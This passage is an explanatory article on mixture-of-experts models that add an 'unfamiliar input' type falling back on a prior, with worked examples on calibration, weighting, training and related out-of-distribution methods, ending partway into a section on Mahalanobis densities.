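# Mixture-of-experts models that fall back on a prior when an input is unfamiliar

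## Why do trained models stay confident on inputs unlike their training data?

A mixture-of-experts model divides its inputs among several specialised predictors, called experts, and combines their answers. One variant also allows for inputs that belong to none of the kinds in the training data. For such an input, the model falls back on a prior, a distribution over the possible answers that its designers chose beforehand. The variant is meant to address a weakness of ordinary neural networks, which often assign high probabilities to their answers on inputs that resemble nothing in their training data.

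### What a model outputs, and what counts as unfamiliar

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The network first computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each of the $K$ classes. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest, 0.67, is the classifier's confidence. A probabilistic regressor predicts a number instead of a class, and a common kind outputs a mean and a variance. Given a photograph of a face, it might predict an age of 34 with a standard deviation of 5 years.

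Researchers call an input unlike the training data "out-of-distribution" (OOD), a term that covers several situations. The input may belong to a new class, as when a classifier of animals and vehicles receives a picture of a house number. It may come from a new domain, where the task is the same but the population is different. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) tests age prediction on faces from ethnic groups missing from the training set, and a protein model on proteins larger than any it had trained on. The input may also be corrupted, as in the same paper's example of a camera-guided robot arm that receives pixels brighter than any in its training images. These situations differ in whether a correct prediction exists. A face from a new population still has a true age to score the prediction against, but no label for an animal or vehicle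 is correct for a house number.

### Why the confidence does not fall

Trained models stay confident on unfamiliar inputs partly because of the softmax. Its outputs sum to one over the known classes, so it divides all the probability among those classes even when a picture shows something else. The function also depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so the probabilities don't show when every class fits the input badly. The network could in principle spread its probability evenly on unfamiliar inputs, but ordinary training doesn't push it to do this because it optimizes the network's answers only on training inputs.

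The rest of this confidence comes from how the class scores behave far from the training data. Many networks use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when an input $x$ is scaled up to $\alpha x$, the confidence of such a network almost always tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Scaling moves the input away from the origin in a straight line. The line can cross only finitely many regions and cannot return to one it has left, so it eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, each score changes at a constant rate. One class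 almost always has the fastest growth, so its lead over the others widens without limit, and the softmax converts that lead into rising confidence.

With two classes, if the lead of one score over the other grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is 0.62 after one unit, 0.88 after four and 0.993 after ten. The theorem requires only the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all scores by a constant, delays the rise in confidence but cannot stop it.

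Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to ordinary images. Hein and colleagues therefore also trained one network on each of four image collections and measured its mean confidence on test images from that collection, on images from other sources and on smoothed random noise.

| Training images | Own test images | Images from elsewhere | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.991 | 0.821 (mostly letters) | 0.463 |
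| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.732 (CIFAR-10 objects) | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 0.949 | 0.800 (house numbers) | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds) | 0.751 | 0.570 (house numbers) | 0.614 |

Confidence drops on unfamiliar images, but not nearly enough. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.80 confidence on house numbers, whereas an even spread over ten classes would give 0.10. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers, so it would not have separated the two groups. When the team scaled up random images beyond the valid pixel range, as in the theorem, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for the MNIST network.

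Overlap between features seems a likelier explanation for the image results than linear growth. A network can map very different inputs to nearly the same features in its last layer, so it may treat an unfamiliar input like a familiar one. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites 2021 work by Pearce and colleagues, who concluded that this overlap matters more than runaway softmax scores. House numbers lie within the same pixel range as photographs of animals, so linear growth is probably not the main cause of the 0.80.

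Changing the activation function does not reliably help. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a GELU network diverged on both sides, even though the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, flattens to zero on one side. Some models do become less confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues proved that in a radial basis function network, whose scores fade to zero with distance from the training points, the probabilities approach an even $1/K$ across $K$ classes.

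Regressors can also stay confident on inputs unlike their training data. In small experiments on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, Ziomek and colleagues found that a standard ReLU network continued the trend it had at the edge of the training range. Adding a single layer norm, an operation that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, kept the predictions bounded. But bounded predictions can still be wrong, and the stated variance need not grow to reflect that. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) illustrates this with a toy regressor that outputs its own variance and still extrapolates overconfidently.

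### Calibration, and two ways to score it

A model has good calibration when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of the days on which a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance, about 30% should turn out wet. The usual summary for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write as

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

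Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $M$ is the number of bins that group them by confidence, and $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ are the accuracy and mean confidence in each bin. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 48 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.8. The other 40 have confidence 0.6, and 26 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

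The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and a useless model can get a perfect score. For example, on data with two equally common classes, a model that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of zero.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoids this. It is the penalty $-\log p(\text{true answer})$, averaged over the predictions. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.11 when the true answer is given a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.61 at 0.01. If a two-class model is right nine times in ten and gives its answer a probability of 0.9 each time, its average NLL is 0.33. If it gives 0.99 each time, the average rises to 0.47, because the penalty for the one mistake grows by more than the penalties for the nine correct answers shrink in total. The NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning that on average no forecast scores better than the true probabilities.

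Both numbers describe the data used to compute them. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set contains few unfamiliar inputs, so a model can do well on it and still be badly wrong elsewhere. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) show this in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, using artificial data with known true probabilities. They generated points of two classes in a plane, mostly within a radius of 20 or 30, and compared four neural-network methods with two Bayesian ones. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the bulk of the test set. At radii of 80 to 120, and again at 700 to 1,000, the ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities, nearly always with almost no uncertainty. A Gaussian process, which reverts to its prior away from the data, stayed near 0.5. The other Bayesian method, a Dirichlet process mixture, started near 0.5 but drifted upwards as the training set grew, which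 they suspect was a numerical fault.

These are toy data in two dimensions, and the paper warns against generalising from them. In the sparse outer part of one test set, however, the networks' confident extrapolation happened to match the true frequencies almost perfectly, and the Bayesian methods were too cautious. Caution far from the data is also an assumption, but when it is wrong, it raises the NLL much less than a confident error does.

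### Noise in the answer and ignorance about the input

A probability of 0.5 can reflect noise in the answer (aleatoric uncertainty) or ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model that predicts steering angles where a road splits. From the middle lane, about half of human drivers go left and half go right. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and more recordings would not change it. There are no recordings from off the road, so many different models that fit the road data equally well make different predictions there. More data could reduce this epistemic uncertainty.

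With a flat prior over a coin's probability of heads, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is $(s+1)/(N+2)$ after $s$ heads in $N$ tosses. This prediction is 0.5 both before any tosses and after 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, but the standard deviation of the belief about the coin falls from 0.29 to 0.005.

Grefsrud and colleagues use the same formula to show why calibration on familiar data and sensible behaviour on unfamiliar data need separate treatment. The plain frequency $s/N$ is unbiased, so it does well on a calibration test. But after a single toss that lands heads, it puts the probability of heads at 1, while the formula with the prior gives 2/3. The prior adds a small bias that is negligible when data are plentiful and useful when they are scarce, and with no data the estimate is simply the prior.

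For regressors there is a matching decomposition. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters of the model and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data, the total variance of a prediction splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x,\theta)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x,\theta]\bigr)$$

where both outer averages run over the parameter values that remain plausible after training. The left-hand term is noise and the right-hand term is ignorance. An ordinary regressor with a variance output has a single fitted $\theta$, so it estimates only the noise. Haußmann and colleagues class an unfamiliar input as a further kind of ignorance, about where the model is valid at all. They note that whether a given method reports more uncertainty in that case depends on the method, since most were only ever calibrated on data from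 one source.

### Experts and a router

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) introduced the mixture of experts. Several small networks, the experts, all receive the same input, and another network, the router (called a gating network in the paper), gives each expert a weight. The weights come from a softmax, so they are positive and sum to one.

Nguyen and Chamroukhi (2017), in *An Introduction to the Practical and Theoretical Aspects of Mixture-of-Experts Modeling*, state the model in terms of a hidden variable $z$, the type of the input:

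$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z=1}^{g} w_z(x)\, p_z(y \mid x)$$

The router gives $w_z(x)$, the probability that the input has type $z$, and expert $z$ gives the prediction $p_z(y \mid x)$ for inputs of that type. The model then averages the experts' predictions, weighted by the router's probabilities, which is called marginalising over the types. If three experts give a diagnosis probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the router weights them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the combined probability is 0.63 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.72. The type can differ from what the model predicts. For example, the type might be the make of scanner that produced an X-ray, while the prediction is the diagnosis.

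The experts specialise because of the training loss. Earlier systems compared the target with the blended output, so each expert learned to correct the errors left by the others. Jacobs and colleagues instead required each expert to produce the whole answer and trained the system on the negative log-likelihood of the mixture, which directs most of the learning on each example to the expert that already fits it best. They trained mixtures of four or eight very simple experts on four vowels spoken by 50 people and tested them on the same vowels spoken by 25 others. Only two or three experts in a mixture ended up with much weight. The mixtures classified 90% of the test cases correctly, the same as ordinary networks of similar size, in about half the training time.

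In large language models such as Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released in 2023, "expert" instead means a block of weights inside a layer. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a router selects two of the layer's eight blocks and passes the weighted sum of their outputs to the next layer. This saves computation because the other six stay idle. No block outputs a probability for an answer, so one cannot simply replace a block with a prior over answers. The experts in a model that falls back on a prior are complete predictors, often separate output heads on top of shared features.

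A mixture of such predictors does not by itself solve the problem, because its weights sum to one over the known types of input, just as class probabilities sum to one over the known classes. Given an X-ray from an unknown make of scanner, the mixture still divides the full weight among the experts for the known makes.

### Detecting an odd input is not predicting for it

A widely used remedy is to train the network to have low confidence on stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) lists noise, corrupted images, blends of classes and unrelated datasets among these stand-ins. The benefit does not always carry over to other inputs. When Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise images, its mean confidence fell from 0.825 to 0.100 on noise and from 0.800 to 0.327 on house numbers. On the photographs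 of CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images, it barely changed, from 0.764 to 0.761.

Another remedy is a detector, which computes a score for how far an input lies from the training data. In the *TrustMix* paper, Ziomek and colleagues point out that even a perfect score does not determine what to predict. Suppose familiar X-rays score below 12 and a new one scores 40. A hospital can send that X-ray to a doctor, which is often enough. But if the next step in the system requires a probability of disease, the score does not provide one. The probability could be 3%, because 3% of patients have the disease, or 50%, because nothing in the image can be trusted, and a score of 40 is equally compatible with both. Choosing between them requires an assumption about what holds where the model has no data. A mixture of experts can express that assumption through an out-of-distribution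 type, an extra type meaning "none of the training types", whose prediction is the fallback prior.

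## How is a prediction computed when one type means "none of the known types"?

An out-of-distribution type lets a mixture of experts move weight away from all of its experts at once. Number the known types from 1 to $K$, and let type 0 mean "none of these". The prediction for an input $x$ is then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,p_k(y \mid x) + w_0(x)\,p_0(y)$$

Here $p_k(y \mid x)$ is the prediction of expert $k$, $p_0(y)$ is the fallback prior, and the $K+1$ weights sum to one. The model behaves like an ordinary mixture of experts when the prior's weight, $w_0(x)$, is close to zero, and its prediction is close to the prior when $w_0(x)$ is close to one. TrustMix, the method of Ziomek and colleagues, starts from the case of a single expert, where the formula combines one trained model with the fallback.

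### Deriving the formula and the weights

Let $z$ be the hidden type of the input. If every input has exactly one type, the law of total probability gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} p(z=k \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z=k)$$

This holds for any $x$, $y$ and $z$. The model's formula comes from replacing $p(y \mid x, z=k)$ with the output of expert $k$, and $p(y \mid x, z=0)$ with the fallback prior.

The weights are the probabilities of the types once the input is known, so Bayes' rule gives them:

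$$w_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,q_k(x)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} \pi_j\,q_j(x)}$$

The type prior $\pi_k$ is the share of inputs that have type $k$. The input density $q_k(x)$ measures how common inputs like $x$ are within that type. Nguyen and Chamroukhi give this rule for known types with Gaussian densities and trace it to 1995 work by Xu and colleagues. Type 0 adds one more term to the sum, and it needs a density of its own. A simple choice is a broad, nearly flat density over everything the sensor could produce. (Estimating the other densities for images or text is much harder, and a later section deals with it.)

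The extra term matters because of what happens far from the training data. There the densities $q_1$ to $q_K$ all become tiny, but an ordinary mixture only compares them with each other. If one is four times as large as the other after accounting for the type priors, it gets 80% of the weight, however small both are. The density of type 0 doesn't shrink in the same way, so the known types also have to beat a fixed standard. The odds of type 0 are

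$$\frac{w_0(x)}{1-w_0(x)} = \frac{\pi_0\,q_0(x)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,q_k(x)}$$

and they grow as the denominator falls.

### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that once the type is 0, the input carries no further information about the answer. This strong assumption is often false. An X-ray from an unknown make of scanner may still show an obvious fracture, and a face from a new population may still obviously be a child's. If $w_0$ is 1 for the X-ray, the model ignores the fracture and returns the prior. Such predictions can still be well calibrated if the prior matches the average frequencies among unfamiliar inputs, but they leave out useful information. Ziomek and colleagues write their fallback as $p_0(y \mid x)$, so a designer could make it depend on the input, although their default does not.

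The formula also assumes that each expert is right about its own type. Type 0 does not correct an expert that is overconfident on familiar inputs. The accuracy of the weights also depends on the type priors and densities used to compute them. If the chosen $q_0$ is ten times too large, the odds of type 0 are also ten times too large.

The type priors can change after training. In *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2025), Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues train one expert per hidden type, then correct the router for a new population. They estimate the new share of each type, multiply each router weight by the ratio of the new share to the old one, and rescale the weights to sum to one. Their method requires that every type in the new population occurred in training, so it can handle a hospital that buys more scanners of a known make, but not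 one that buys scanners of an unknown make. With type 0 in the model, the same correction covers a change in the share of unfamiliar inputs, if someone can estimate that share.

### A classifier with two experts

Suppose a classifier reads X-rays from two makes of scanner and chooses among three diagnoses: healthy, pneumonia and tumour. For some X-ray, the expert for the first make gives probabilities of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and the expert for the second gives (0.20, 0.70, 0.10). The fallback prior is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). The table shows how the weights are calculated for a familiar and an unfamiliar X-ray.

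| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type prior | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Density at the familiar X-ray | 0.045 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Weight for the familiar X-ray | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Density at the unfamiliar X-ray | 0.000042 | 0.000021 | 0.006 |
| Weight for the unfamiliar X-ray | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

For the familiar X-ray, the probability of "healthy" is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.836. The same sum for the other diagnoses gives 0.134 and 0.030. If the experts output the same probabilities for the unfamiliar X-ray, as overconfident networks might, the new weights give about (0.513, 0.295, 0.192), which is nearly the prior.

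Without type 0, the same densities would give the two experts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the unfamiliar X-ray, and the prediction would be (0.76, 0.20, 0.04). If the patient has a tumour, the NLL is 3.3 for that prediction and 1.7 with the fallback. If the patient is healthy, the NLL is 0.27 without the fallback and 0.67 with it, so the fallback does worse, but by a smaller margin.

The type prior affects the prediction even for the familiar X-ray. If half of all inputs were unfamiliar instead of a tenth, and the ratio between the two makes of scanner stayed the same, $w_0$ would rise from 0.02 to about 0.16, and the probability of "healthy" would fall from 0.84 to 0.79.

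### A regressor, and why its variance peaks in the middle

For a regressor, take one expert that predicts a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 1, and a fallback prior with mean 4 and variance 9. The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of the two means. Its variance follows from the law of total variance, here applied to the hidden type:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{(1-w_0)\,\sigma_1^2 + w_0\,\sigma_0^2}_{\text{within types}} + \underbrace{w_0(1-w_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}_{\text{between types}}$$

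| $w_0$ | Mean | Variance within types | Variance between types | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 9.88 | 1.16 | 0.71 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The total variance reaches its maximum of 14.4 at $w_0 = 0.61$, and it exceeds the prior's own variance of 9 for every $w_0$ between 0.22 and 1. At intermediate values of $w_0$, the total includes both the noise within each type and the uncertainty about whether the answer is close to 10 or spread widely around 4. This second part disappears when $w_0$ reaches 1. The variance peaks before $w_0 = 1$ only when the squared distance between the two means, here 36, is larger than the difference between the two variances, here 8. If the expert predicted 6 instead of 10, the squared distance would be 4, and the variance would rise steadily to 9.

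The total variance is therefore a poor signal that an input is unfamiliar, because a half-familiar input can have a larger variance than a completely unfamiliar one. The variance between types is also a poor signal. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes work by Choi and colleagues, who split the variance of a mixture into the variance between types and the variance within them, and used the split to distinguish missing data from heavy noise. With a fallback prior, this method fails for completely unfamiliar inputs, because at $w_0 = 1$ the variance between types is zero and all of the uncertainty is in the prior's variance. The weight $w_0$ is a more direct signal.

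### What a single Gaussian leaves out

In regression, Ziomek and colleagues replace the mixture with one Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, for computational convenience. This keeps the numbers in the table above but loses the mixture's shape. At $w_0 = 0.5$, the mixture has a sharp peak at 10 and a broad peak near 4, with a dip around 7. The single Gaussian peaks at 7, so it overstates the probability of answers near 7 by a factor of about 2.5 and understates the probability of answers near 10 by a factor of about 2.7.

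The loss may be more serious when $w_0$ is small. At $w_0 = 0.02$, the mixture assigns a probability of 1.3% to an answer below 5, nearly all of it from the fallback prior. The single Gaussian, with mean 9.88 and variance 1.9, assigns 0.02%, about seventy times less. If a value below 5 means that a part will fail, the two predictions could lead to different decisions.

A different shortcut is to average the experts' means and variances and leave out the spread between the means. In *CoCoAFusE* (2025), Raffa Ugolini, Tanelli and Breschi call this blending, as opposed to mixing. Their example combines Gaussians centred at −2 and 3, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.7 and weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The blend is a Gaussian centred at 1 with a variance of 0.36, whereas the mixture would have a variance of about 6.4. They argue that blending suits systems that move smoothly between regimes, for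 which a mixture produces artificial double peaks and needlessly wide intervals. Their model shifts between blending and mixing depending on the input.

Blending seems wrong for type 0, though, because an input that is hard to place is still either familiar or unfamiliar. If the expert applies, the answer is near 10, and if it doesn't, the answer follows the prior. Neither case makes 7 especially likely.

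### Exact averaging against its alternatives

In *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence*, Self and Cheeseman (1987) argue against the common practice of choosing the best model and then predicting as if it were true. Their example is a manufacturer who finds that 6% of its pins are defective and guarantees at most 10 defects in a box of 100. If the 6% is exact, 3.8% of boxes will break the guarantee. But if the figure comes from a sample of only 100 pins, the true rate could be higher or lower, and averaging over the possible rates predicts that 9.9% of boxes will break it. With a sample of 10,000 pins, the two methods give nearly the same prediction.

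The same argument applies to choosing one type. The table shows the average NLL of several predictions in the regression example. Half of the inputs really are of type 0, and their answers follow the prior.

| Prediction at $w_0 = 0.5$ | Average NLL |
|---|---|
| Exact mixture | 2.50 |
| One Gaussian with the same mean and variance (7 and 14) | 2.74 |
| Blend (mean 7, variance 5) | 3.12 |
| Fallback prior alone | 3.30 |
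| Expert alone | 12.42 |

The exact mixture is bound to rank first here, because the NLL is a proper scoring rule and the example assumes the weights are correct. In practice they won't be, but even with $w_0$ still set to 0.5, the mixture beats the expert alone as long as more than about 3% of such inputs are really of type 0. The threshold is this low because an expert with a variance of 1 gets a very high NLL on answers that are six units away.

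A threshold on $w_0$ is a version of choosing one type. The model uses its experts when $w_0$ is below a value such as 0.5, and otherwise returns the prior or hands the input to a person. The weights can be less accurate than when they are used to average predictions, since $w_0$ only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. A threshold also makes sense when a person is available to handle rejected inputs. *EMOE* (2024), for example, trains a network with several expert heads, partly on artificial points beyond the edge of the training data, and uses its estimated confidence to decide which predictions to reject. A threshold is less suitable when the next step needs a distribution, because the prediction can change abruptly. As $w_0$ passes 0.5 in the regression example, the prediction jumps from a mean of 10 and a variance of 1 to a mean of 4 and a variance of 9, even though the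 input has hardly changed.

Classifiers can also average the class scores (the logits) before the softmax, as a mixture of five experts in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) does. Averaging logits instead of probabilities can undo the fallback, because it is equivalent to multiplying the experts' probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and then rescaling. One very small probability can then pull the whole product down.

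Suppose an overconfident expert gives (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) on an unfamiliar input, the prior is again (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), and $w_0$ is 0.8. Averaging the probabilities gives the top class 0.60, while averaging the logits gives it 0.78. If the expert instead gives the other two classes a probability of one in a million each, averaging the probabilities still gives 0.60, but averaging the logits gives 0.93. A ReLU network can become this extreme far from the training data, where its scores can grow without limit. Averaging the probabilities keeps every class at or above $w_0\,p_0(y)$, however extreme the experts are. TrustMix also works with logits, but it corrects for their uncertainty.

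Exact averaging rarely requires much computation in this kind of model. When the experts are output heads on shared features, computing all of them takes little more work than computing one.

### Training by the mixture likelihood

The usual training objective is the log-likelihood of the whole mixture, summed over the training examples:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x_i)\,p_k(y_i \mid x_i) + w_0(x_i)\,p_0(y_i)\Bigr)$$

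Training generally has no closed-form solution, so it proceeds in small steps. A common method, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between working out which expert best accounts for each example and refitting the experts to match. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) uses EM to fit mixtures of three Gaussian experts, without a type 0.

Both EM and gradient descent depend on how much of an example each type accounts for after the answer is known, a quantity called its responsibility:

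$$r_k = \frac{w_k(x)\,p_k(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

If the weights come from a softmax over router scores, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the score of type 0 is $r_0 - w_0$. Training therefore raises the weight of type 0 on examples where the prior predicted the answer better than the whole mixture did, and lowers it elsewhere.

In the X-ray example, $w_0$ is 0.02 for the familiar image. If the patient is healthy, $r_0$ is 0.012, so the weight of type 0 goes down. If the patient has a tumour, $r_0$ is 0.13, so the weight goes up. Training on familiar data can therefore make type 0 account for mislabelled or difficult examples of known types, where the answer is surprising but the input is familiar.

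Even that signal is weak when the experts are good. If the true frequencies of the diagnoses match the experts' combined prediction, the average $r_0$ is 0.0195, almost the same as the 0.02 that the model started with, so the answers move $w_0$ towards zero only slowly.

The inputs have a stronger effect if the model also learns the type priors from them. In EM, the new $\pi_0$ is the average weight of type 0 over the training set. If we ignore the diagnoses and suppose that every training image had the same weights as the familiar X-ray, one pass would lower $\pi_0$ from 0.1 to 0.02, and the next would lower it to 0.003. This correctly estimates the share of unfamiliar inputs in the training set, which has hardly any. But the model needs the share it will meet in use, and the training set contains no information about that.

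For the same reason, the fallback prior should stay fixed during training. If it has free parameters, training will raise the likelihood by turning it into one more expert on familiar data. The designer has to fix $\pi_0$, $q_0$ and $p_0$ by assumption, or supply stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. TrustMix avoids such stand-ins by learning from differences in familiarity within an ordinary validation set.

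### How close existing systems come

There doesn't seem to be a tested system that combines a router, several specialised heads and a named out-of-distribution type that returns a prior. The closest statistical model is the Dirichlet process mixture, which groups data into clusters without fixing the number of clusters in advance. A new input joins a cluster of $n_k$ training examples with prior probability $n_k/(\alpha+n)$ and starts a new cluster with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$, where $n$ is the total number of examples and $\alpha$ is a positive constant.

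*Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Generalized Linear Models* (Hannah, Blei and Powell, 2009) gives each cluster its own simple regression, such as a straight line. To predict, the model weights each cluster by its size and its input density at $x$. It also includes a term for a new cluster, whose density and predicted answer are averages over all the clusters that the prior allows. This is the type 0 formula in different notation, with $\pi_0 = \alpha/(\alpha+n)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 999$ examples, $\pi_0$ is 0.001.

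The first difference is that the assumed share of new types shrinks as the training set grows, whether or not new types actually become rarer. The second is that the new cluster's prediction can depend on the input. If the prior for the slopes is centred on zero, the expected answer is the same for every input, but the spread grows with distance from the origin because uncertainty about the slope has a larger effect there.

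Shahbaba and Neal (2007), in *Nonlinear Models Using Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, had already built a version for classification. Their prior treats all classes alike, so a new cluster gives each of $J$ classes a probability of $1/J$. They trained the model on 100 artificial examples from two clusters and tested it on 9,900 more, repeating the experiment 50 times. It averaged 89.2% accuracy, against 83.6% for the best rival. On data from a smooth function with no clusters, its lead was smaller, at 77.8% to 75.6%. These results support using local experts, but the test data came from the same source as the training data. Hannah and colleagues tested their model on cosmic background radiation, concrete strength and solar flare counts, also without a separate test on unfamiliar inputs. The term for a new cluster probably had little effect on the results of either study.

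The closest tested deep network is an ensemble in *Natural Posterior Network* (2021), by Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues. Each member $k$ outputs a prediction $\chi_k$ and an amount of evidence $n_k$, which acts like a number of observations and falls towards zero where the training data are thin. The ensemble combines them with a prior:

$$\chi = \frac{n_0\,\chi_0 + \sum_k n_k\,\chi_k}{n_0 + \sum_k n_k}$$

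For a classifier, $\chi$ is a list of class probabilities, so this is the mixture formula with $w_k$ equal to member $k$'s share of the total evidence. Charpentier and colleagues set $n_0$ to the number of classes. With three classes, evidence of 135 and 12 from two members gives them weights of 0.90 and 0.08 and the prior a weight of 0.02, as for the familiar X-ray. If the evidence is only 0.13 and 0.03, the prior's weight is 0.95. For a regressor, the formula averages the first two moments of the answer, so the spread between the means still adds to the predicted variance, but the prediction has a single peak.

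However, the members all learn the same task from the same data instead of specialising in different types, and their evidence adds up. If one member and the prior each have evidence of 3, each gets half the weight. With five identical members, the prior's weight would fall to a sixth, even though there is no new data. In a mixture over types, five copies of an expert would have to share the prior probability of a single type, so $w_0$ wouldn't change.

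The results are good for detecting unfamiliar inputs and mixed for calibration. Trained on CIFAR-10, the ensemble reached 89.2% accuracy, against 90.0% for an ordinary ensemble. Its detection score, out of 100, was 82.1 against 74.2 for telling celebrity photographs from CIFAR-10 images, and 83.2 against 82.5 for house numbers. In regression, its calibration error was worse than the ordinary ensemble's on both datasets in one comparison, at 5.5 against 2.7 on robot-arm data and 5.6 against 3.8 on concrete. The tests on new datasets measured how well the uncertainty separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but not how well the prior predicts the unfamiliar ones.

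Several recent mixtures of experts compute something like $w_0$ but don't use it to weight a prior. *MARVEL* (2026) adds an extra class to each of three classifiers, trains a separate "Outlier Expert", and averages their outputs into a score for unfamiliarity. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives each expert one extra class for images outside its own group. When a model with type 0 assigns "unknown" a probability of 0.95, it spreads that 0.95 over the possible answers according to the prior. The same probability on an extra class, like any detector's score, doesn't determine what to predict.

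Other systems lose the information when they rescale the weights. In *Divide, Weight, and Route* (2025), each of three experts has an extra output that scores, from 0 to 1, whether the input belongs to its classes. The system then normalises these scores into routing weights. If normalising means dividing by their sum, scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, which may mean that no expert applies, give the same weights as 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4.

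Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, do something similar for time series. They compare each expert's uncertainty on a new dataset with its uncertainty on its own training data, keep the experts with the lowest ratios, and weight them by the inverse of the ratio. Only the relative sizes of the ratios affect the weights, so ratios of 50 and 100 give the same weights as ratios of 1 and 2, which are 2/3 and 1/3. Across seven new datasets, the average NLL was 0.836 with this method and 0.907 with routing by dataset similarity. But the system chooses its weights once per dataset and then trains a new forecasting head on labelled examples from that dataset, so it learns to predict for the new data instead of falling back on a prior.

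## How can a model recognise an unfamiliar input without examples of one?

A model that weights its types by Bayes' rule needs an input density for each one. If those densities are good, the model can detect an unfamiliar input without examples of one, because such an input is improbable under every known type. Densities over raw pixels are hard to estimate, so most methods instead use features $\phi(x)$, the few hundred numbers that a trained network computes from input $x$ just before its output.

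### One Gaussian for each type

The simplest density is a Gaussian. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, describe the standard recipe, which they trace to 2018 work by Lee and colleagues. Run the training set through the network, and average the features of each type to get its centre $\mu_k$. Then pool all the deviations from those centres into one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which every type shares. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to type $k$ is

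$$d_k(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_k)$$

Suppose the features of a type have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A point 5 units from the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 if it lies along the wide direction and 5 if it lies along the narrow one. The image studies below use class labels as types, but the method works for any grouping of the training data.

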